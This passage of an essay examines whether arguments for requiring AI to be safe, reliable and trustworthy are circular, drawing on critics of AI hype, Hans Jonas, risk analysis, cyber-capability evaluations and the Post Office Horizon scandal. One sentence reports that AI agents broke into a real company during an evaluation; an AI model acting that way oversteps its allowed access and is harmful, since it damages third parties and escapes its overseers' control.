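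### Warnings as proof of power

The leaders of AI companies sometimes warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Critics suspect that listeners take such warnings as proof of power and then take power as proof of danger:

1. People who know AI well rightly warn that it could cause a catastrophe.
2. Only a powerful technology could cause a catastrophe.
3. Therefore, AI is powerful.
4. A powerful technology is dangerous.
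5. Therefore, AI could cause a catastrophe, and the warnings are right.

This argument is circular because the word "rightly" in the first line already contains the conclusion. Without that word, the first line means only that people have given warnings, and the third line no longer follows. Evidence of what AI can do, gathered without relying on anyone's warnings, would break the circle.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, make the first half of this objection. They argue that claiming a technology can destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power", and with it its market value. They compare the alarm over AI to what sociologists call a moral panic, in which newspapers and officials exaggerate the threat from an unpopular group. With AI, they argue, the leaders and major investors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spread the alarm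 about their own products while asking for capital, energy and looser environmental rules to build them faster.

Luccioni and LaCroix think that opponents of AI make this worse without meaning to. Protesters carry posters of killer robots, and vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montréal. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that by treating AI as a single agent with a will of its own, protesters endorse the picture that helps companies sell it. The public then talks less about water, electricity, working conditions and who owns the data. Fear may also lead to licensing rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

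Other critics have tested the argument that AI could lead to human extinction against the standards of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that honest communication must be true, sincere and in keeping with accepted norms. They doubt that some of the warnings are sincere, because a technology that looks more powerful attracts more money to make it safe. They also point to a speech to the United Nations in September 2023, in which Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said governments should not ignore an expert consensus on the danger. Experts disagreed about the danger at the time, and the British government was trying to make Britain an AI superpower.

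These critics also argue that the warnings have no sound scientific basis, though they admit that some of the people who warn about extinction are probably sincere. They think consciousness and intelligence depend on living in a body among other people and can't be explained by the material of the brain alone, so they see no good reason to expect a machine that surpasses human intelligence. Even if they are right, AI could still be dangerous, because a program can break into a computer network without understanding anything in the philosophers' sense.

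Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a loop in which uncertainty leaves room for exciting stories, the stories attract investment, and the investment makes the stories look credible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. OpenAI, for example, raised 40 billion dollars in 2025, partly to pursue AGI. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" is hard to check because the promised transformation of civilisation has no stated date. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that the same founder may offer both the danger and the protection against it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also co-founded Worldcoin, which promises an identity system for a world full of AI.

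Some of these promises are easier to check than Belsunces Gonçalves suggests. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and people can compare that with what happens if they agree on what AGI is. More importantly, Belsunces Gonçalves describes a feedback loop rather than a circular argument, and Luccioni and LaCroix mostly do too. Warnings may well attract money that pays for more capable systems, which then give people more to warn about. If so, the systems really do become more powerful, and the later warnings are better founded than the earlier ones.

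The strength of the loop is also uncertain. Luccioni and LaCroix do not measure whether a company's value rises after its leaders warn of disaster. Researchers could compare share prices or funding before and after such statements, but they would need to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of new products announced around the same time.

A warning from someone with a motive to exaggerate is weaker evidence, but it is still some evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous. Company leaders would warn the public 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings bring in money either way. Their warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 36%. A researcher with nothing to sell might warn 80% of the time if AI were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't, so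 the researcher's warning would raise the estimate from 30% to about 77%.

The reasoning becomes circular when people count the same warning more than once. The listener, whose estimate is now 36%, might decide that AI must be more powerful than it seemed, that the leaders' warning is therefore more credible, and that the estimate should rise again because of it. Counting the warning three times brings the estimate to about 50%, although the listener has learned nothing since first hearing it. Something similar can happen even if no one person reasons badly, when a politician repeats a company's warning, a newspaper reports the politician's remarks, and readers take these for three independent opinions.

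### Power as the only reason

Someone might also accept that AI is powerful and still not see why it should follow these principles in particular. The argument would then be:

1. AI is powerful.
2. Therefore, AI must be trustworthy, safe, reliable and secure.

The argument is incomplete rather than circular. Its premise neither contains nor depends on the conclusion, but the argument needs a further premise that every powerful technology must have these four properties, and that doesn't seem to be true. The printing press changed Europe enormously, but nobody would have asked whether a press was trustworthy. Dynamite has to be safe to handle, but people don't require it to be fair or explainable.

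A technology's power doesn't determine whether people should restrain it. A general may conclude from AI's power that the army needs it quickly, and a campaigner may conclude that governments should ban it. The expert group's draft moves directly from AI's transformative force to the prosperity and growth that "Europe must strive to achieve", and discusses the risks only in the next paragraph. Power also doesn't determine what the rules should require. It can be a reason to publish how a model works, so that outsiders can find its faults, or to keep this secret, so that attackers can't find them.

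Between the draft and final versions of the guidelines, the group removed doing good from its list of principles, merged several requirements and added one on society and the environment. AI changed little in those sixteen weeks, so its power can't explain these changes. The group must have had other reasons, most likely public comments and concern for rights.

This complaint is therefore unfair to the European guidelines, which offer rights as a basis for the principles. It applies better to documents that list principles without explaining where they come from. Only one of the eight healthcare guidelines explained the theory behind its list, which it took from bioethics and human rights, and two others referred to that explanation. The researchers who analysed the guidelines objected that readers have to work out for themselves what the principles mean and how to apply them. Their objection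 is close to the complaint about the gap, but they didn't connect it with power, and the version that does is a reconstruction.

An official who is asked why a powerful technology must be trustworthy, safe, reliable and secure might answer that the word "powerful" implies it. This closes the gap between the premise that AI is powerful and the principles, but it makes the argument circular, because nobody could then agree that AI is powerful without already agreeing to the principles.

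### How undefined words hide a circle

"AI must be safe because it must be safe" would persuade nobody, but the same circularity is harder to notice when the reason and the conclusion use different words, as with the supplier's "high-risk". Readers can test such a sentence by replacing each important word with its definition and checking whether the reason still differs from the conclusion. The test works only if the writer has defined the words or is willing to define them.

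Writers often call AI "powerful" without defining the word. It can mean that a system does many tasks well, that it could do great harm, that it will change society, that it gives its owner control over other people, or that investors will pay a lot for it. A writer may show that AI is powerful in one sense and draw a conclusion that requires another. This equivocation is a different fault from circularity, but it can hide a circular argument, because two uses of the same word look like one well-supported claim.

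The meaning of "AI" can shift in the same way. Luccioni and LaCroix identify three problems with the word. First, people use it for techniques, products, data centres and machines that don't exist yet, among other things. Second, they disagree about what qualifies as AI. South Korea and Kazakhstan, for instance, define AI in law by its ability to imitate human thinking, whereas the European Union stresses how autonomously a system works. Third, the things people call AI may have no common nature.

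Luccioni and LaCroix give an example from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang said in 2026 that the world would burn a lot more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". They reply that the models most useful for climate research are mostly small predictive ones, while the new data centres mainly serve language models that need far more energy. Huang's statement seems to make sense because the name "AI" covers both the models that could help the climate and the ones the extra fuel would power.

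The argument that infers AI's power from warnings about it, then uses that power to support the warnings, benefits from the same shift in what "AI" refers to. A warning may be about a future machine that outwits its makers, while customers are impressed by the power of a chatbot on sale today. When both are called "AI", the danger of one seems to confirm the power of the other. Naming the system in each sentence shows that these are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

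Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they conclude that policies for "AI" must fail if the word doesn't refer to a single kind of thing. "Vehicle" covers bicycles and lorries, which have little in common mechanically, and traffic law still works because legislators write different rules for each. The AI Act similarly applies its strictest duties to particular uses.

A clear definition can also produce an empty argument. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least 100 billion dollars in profits. By that definition, "AGI will be enormously profitable" is true whatever the technology turns out to be, so it gives nobody a reason to invest. An investor would need to know whether the company can build a system that earns that much, which the definition doesn't establish.

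If Stamboliev and Christiaens are right, the expert group deliberately left "trustworthy" undefined to keep its members in agreement. Without a definition, a company can show that its product is robust, call it trustworthy, and ask the public to rely on it as they would on something that respects their interests. Stamboliev and Christiaens want ethicists to stop protecting the agreement and argue openly for their own meaning, even where it conflicts with what companies want. Those ethicists would probably lose some influence with companies, but other people could see which meaning an argument relies on.

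A measurable definition avoids the circle but can fail in other ways. In October 2023 an American executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer could count the operations without first agreeing that the model was dangerous or that anyone ought to regulate it. But the count is a crude measure of what a model can do, and Luccioni and LaCroix complain that the order was out of date almost as soon as it took effect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

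## The reply that power is a good reason

A lorry driver has to take more care than a pedestrian, because a careless lorry driver can easily kill someone. That reason depends on what a lorry can do, but nobody would call it circular. Defenders of the principles for AI can likewise argue that the more harm someone could do to others, the more care that person owes them.

### Jonas on power and responsibility

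In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), the philosopher Hans Jonas turned this thought into a general theory. He argued that older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, suited people whose actions didn't reach far. Farmers and fishermen could wrong the people around them, but they could not exhaust the earth or the sea with ploughs and nets. Anyone of good will could see what an act would do, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for an act's unintended later effects.

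Jonas thought modern technology had changed this. Its effects spread across the planet and far into the future, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so people keep facing situations in which past experience is no help. Ignorance is therefore no longer an excuse, and people have a duty to find out what their actions will do. People must also recognise what they don't know, because they learn to build things faster than they learn to predict the results. Jonas wanted responsibility to be "coextensive with the range of our power". *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, develops his theory in response to nuclear war, environmental destruction and genetic engineering.

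In *The Concept of Responsibility*, Jonas argued that people must review the ethics they inherited, because technological power has changed the nature and scope of human action and an ethics has to match the kinds of action it governs. A critic can accept that human action has changed but deny that anything new follows, since "do not harm others" already covers polluting the sea. Jonas disagreed, but the old rule is enough for defenders of the AI principles, as long as it requires more of people who can do more harm.

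They can also avoid the weakest part of Jonas's theory. His highest rule is to act in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", which assumes that humanity ought to go on existing. He admitted that logic can't establish this, because the idea of humanity ending involves no contradiction. Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, explains that Jonas turned to metaphysics to derive what ought to be from what is. A dissertation on Jonas, *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, calls the resulting argument "ultimately untenable" but also tries to repair it. Customers who lose money or records to an AI system already exist, so the shop's duty to them doesn't depend on whether future generations ought to exist.

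Rosół (2020), in *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, quotes another remark by Jonas, from 1976: "Power conjoined with reason carries responsibility with it." On this view, responsibility falls on people who can understand what they are doing, so someone who holds the view can demand safe AI without treating the machine as a moral agent. Ryan feared that the phrase "trustworthy AI" would encourage people to treat machines that way.

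### How much more care

Risk analysts reach a similar conclusion when they multiply the probability and severity of a harm by the number of decisions a system makes.

Suppose a bank clerk handles 100 mortgage applications a year and a program handles a million. Both wrongly refuse one applicant in 1,000, and each wrong refusal costs the applicant 5,000 dollars. The expected harm is 500 dollars a year from the clerk and 5 million from the program. A second check that catches half the mistakes would save the clerk's applicants 250 dollars a year and the program's 2.5 million. If the check costs 100,000 dollars a year, Learned Hand's test would require it for the program but not for the clerk.

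The program's owner owes applicants more than the clerk does, even though each applicant faces the same one-in-1,000 risk either way, because protecting them costs less per person. The check is worth 2.50 dollars to each applicant. It costs ten cents each when spread over a million applicants, but 1,000 dollars each when spread over the clerk's hundred. Wide reach therefore makes it reasonable to demand precautions that would be extravagant on a small scale.

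### The argument with its missing premise

"AI is powerful, so it must be safe" leaves out the duty that connects the two claims. With the duty included, the argument is:

1. Some AI systems can seriously harm people who have not agreed to the risk.
2. People must take reasonable precautions before they expose others to a risk of serious harm, and a greater risk calls for greater precautions.
3. Making these systems safe, reliable and secure is a reasonable precaution.
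4. Therefore, the people who build and use these systems must make them safe, reliable and secure.

The argument is circular only if one of the other lines depends on line 4 for support. The evidence for line 1 comes from tests and accidents. People accepted line 2 for surgeons and drivers long before anyone built an AI system. Line 3 depends on how burdensome the precautions are and how much harm they prevent. A person could believe all three without having thought about line 4.

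The premises of every valid argument together contain its conclusion, so a sceptic might object to any valid argument, as to this one, that the first three lines already contain the fourth. For example, the premises that copper is a metal and that metals expand when heated entail that copper expands when heated, but nobody needs that conclusion to find out whether copper is a metal.

The second line is also more than a truism. It requires precautions in advance, whereas someone could argue that companies may sell risky products as long as they pay for the damage. The usual answer is that nobody can compensate the dead, and that a company may not have enough money to compensate everyone else. The line also requires precautions in proportion to the risk, so the same short checklist won't be enough for every product. This is more specific than "AI must be safe", though it doesn't set a numerical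 standard.

The conclusion is narrower than the official principles. It doesn't cover a program that recommends films, unless a bad recommendation can do serious harm. It requires reliability only where a failure would hurt someone. It also leaves out trustworthiness, which needs its own justification.

### Waelen on protection against power

Waelen (2022) offers one possible reason in *Why AI ethics is a critical theory*. A critical theory, in the broad sense, studies how some people dominate others and aims to change that. Waelen argues that AI ethics has the same purpose, because its main principles all protect people's power over their own lives or protect them from the power of others.

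Power here has four aspects: an ability that someone gains or loses, something one person exercises over another, a feature of a society's structure, and an influence that shapes how people behave and develop. Waelen puts transparency and privacy under the first, because people who know what happens to their information can control it. Fairness protects people against imbalances of power in society.

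Trustworthiness fits this scheme too. Customers of the refund shop depend on a decision they can't make themselves, and they need to know that the shop won't exploit that dependence. The shop therefore has a reason to be trustworthy even if its software is simple and each refund is small.

However, the scheme is broad enough to fit almost any moral demand. Honesty, for example, gives people the power to make informed choices, and promise-keeping gives them the power to plan. So the fact that the AI principles also fit the scheme doesn't show that they are justified. Justifying them requires a further premise, that nobody should be at the mercy of someone else's unchecked decisions. Many people accept this premise, and it doesn't depend on the AI principles, so the argument still isn't circular.

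Waelen's kind of power also differs from the kind companies usually advertise. A bank has power over an applicant whether it uses the most advanced model or a spreadsheet.

### Evidence from people who don't sell AI

The claim that AI can do serious harm needs support from people who don't profit from it. Hacking is a good test case, because in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos Preview, was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. The company restricted access to the model.

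Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks on exploiting flaws into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

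The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search for flaws, so some of the rise may be due to more searching rather than better searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

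Epoch AI's analysis is independent, but many of the scores it uses come from the companies' own reports. The British government ran its own tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. The journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, which is stronger evidence of possible harm than any simulation.

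The newest evidence concerns encryption. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

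Two governments have confirmed that the weaknesses are real, but neither expects a disaster soon. Whitehouse saw "no immediate threat" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The British prime minister's office agreed that the risk to encryption may be serious but is neither imminent nor widespread (The News International, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026).

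This is good evidence for the first line of the argument, which requires only that some AI systems *can* do serious harm. It is much weaker evidence of how *likely* that harm is, which the second line also depends on. For example, the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years. This is a forecast, and it accompanies a call for investment in security, so the centre has a reason to stress the danger, although it does not sell AI.

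### Capability is not yet power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University object to arguments based directly on what a model can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but they think people can control how much power a capable system gets.

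The refund agent can delete 10,000 records in a shop that gives it access to the database, but none in a shop that only lets it write suggestions for a clerk, even though the model and its capability are the same in both. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend measures around the model, such as giving each system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit.

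They don't deny that AI is powerful. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they ask people to treat AI like "other powerful general-purpose technologies", much as the European expert group did. They add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

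Two events of 2026 count against the claim about deployment. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation. Unreleased models found the weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their defences before anyone had used those weaknesses in an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the agents did harm only because the barriers around them failed, and that a weakness in encryption is harmless until a person or a machine exploits it. That answer keeps the distinction between capability and power, but it makes the boundary between development and deployment less useful, because a company that tests a capable model on a computer with a route to the internet has already given it some power.

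In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defended the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, argues that the better question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. It also predicts that events will refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

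Both sides can agree that the premise "Some AI systems can seriously harm people" in the argument from harm should be corrected to refer to systems in the settings where people use them, with the access and permissions people have given them. An inspector can then check the premise for a particular product, and a company can sometimes meet its duty by reducing the product's access instead of improving the model.

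### Horizon, an ordinary program

Software doesn't have to be very capable, or even use AI, to ruin lives. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argues in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that AI can cause harm without being AGI.

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Futjitsu's British arm. The sub-postmasters who ran local branches used it to record sales and cash. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually made the sub-postmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon. The Post Office itself was the prosecutor in about 700 of these cases.

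Many of the shortfalls were not real. At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, the screen froze while someone was confirming a delivery of 8,000 pounds in cash. Each further press of the key recorded the delivery again without showing it, and Horizon then showed 24,000 pounds missing. In December 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. In 2024 lawmakers in London and Edinburgh passed laws that quashed most of the convictions.

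Horizon mostly did arithmetic, but it became dangerous because branches could not do their accounts without it and people in authority trusted its figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The sub-postmasters rarely had such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have shown a fault.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that belief. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and one account in 10,000 shows a large false shortfall, which makes 12 false shortfalls a year. A shop that used the program only for its own books would regard such rare errors as a nuisance. But if 12 real thefts a year also cause large shortfalls, and courts treat a shortfall as proof of theft, half of the people they convict will be innocent, even though the software is right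 99.99% of the time.

The case for making Horizon reliable therefore depends on power in Waelen's sense rather than on how advanced the technology was, because the Post Office could take sub-postmasters' money and bring them to court. Horizon also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, since it changed people's lives once judges and managers acted on what it displayed. It was dangerous because it gave some people's decisions more force and left others less able to challenge them, which the phrase "powerful technology" describes poorly.

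### Reasons that don't mention power

Lawyers and economists have other reasons for demanding safe products, and none of them requires the product to be powerful.

The modern duty of care in British law comes from a 1932 House of Lords case. May Donoghue had fallen ill in 1928 after drinking from a bottle of ginger beer that, she said, contained a decomposed snail. The Lords held that a manufacturer owes care to people it can foresee harming, even if they bought nothing from it. This duty is close to the neighbour ethics that Jonas thought modern technology had outgrown, but it extends easily to distant strangers as long as the harm is foreseeable.

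Product liability is stricter, because a victim needn't prove that the maker was careless. The European Union's revised directive on defective products explicitly covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts judge this by how the maker presented the product and how people will foreseeably use it, as well as by what the law already demands. The test could become circular if people were entitled to expect only the safety that the law already demands.

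A right protects someone even when violating it would do little harm and benefit many others. For instance, an accused person has a right to a fair trial even if the prosecution's software rarely makes mistakes. That right can be a reason to make the prosecution prove that its evidence is sound, though it doesn't set an acceptable error rate for the software.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer an economic reason. Garment factories, meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies competed by cutting corners on safety. Customers and workers couldn't easily judge the danger, and the companies didn't bear the cost when someone got hurt. Government regulation ended this by making companies pay for being unsafe.

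| Reason | What it could require of the refund agent's supplier | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, such as lost records | Accidents that happen despite reasonable care, and often purely financial losses |
| Product liability | Compensation for damage from defects, even without carelessness | Purely financial losses, such as a wrongly refused refund |
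| Rights | A way for customers to challenge a refusal or protect their data | How many errors are acceptable |
| Shifted costs | Paying for the harm it causes, or meeting a public standard | Harms that customers can easily judge for themselves |

Product liability would have done little for the sub-postmasters, who lost mainly money, reputation and liberty. Their right to a fair trial is a much better fit for the wrong they suffered, and a duty of care fits it partly. No single reason on the list supports all four principles, so a government that wants all four has to combine several reasons.

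These reasons also show that AI's power makes an ordinary duty more demanding. Someone who makes ginger beer has a duty not to poison people. A company whose model could help attackers break into thousands of networks has the same kind of duty, but it must spend far more to meet it, and regulators have a stronger reason to check the model before release instead of waiting for victims to sue.

### What is left of the four objections

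The suspicion that "powerful" merely repeats "harmful" is much less plausible once the speaker says which system could harm whom. For example, the claim about Mythos Preview's hacking ability was not true by definition, because Epoch AI could have found that the model was on trend. However, "safe" still means almost nothing if it is defined only as "free of intolerable risk" and nobody has decided what is tolerable.

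The argument from harm gives a different reason for making AI trustworthy. It doesn't defend the idea that AI should be trustworthy so that people will adopt it, and adopted because it is trustworthy, so documents that rely mainly on adoption are still open to the objection.

At least for hacking and encryption, outside tests provide evidence of AI's power that doesn't depend on companies' warnings, so using that power to support the warnings isn't circular. The argument remains circular for human extinction, which no test has measured. The tests also don't show that company leaders are sincere, or that their warnings attract no money.

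Critics are right that power alone can't justify the principles. Adding a duty to protect others from serious harm justifies requiring safety and security, as well as reliability wherever a failure would hurt someone. Justifying trustworthiness takes the further premise that people shouldn't be at the mercy of decisions they can't challenge. That premise applies equally to a bank that uses a spreadsheet and one that uses an AI system, so it gives no reason to demand trustworthiness of AI in particular.
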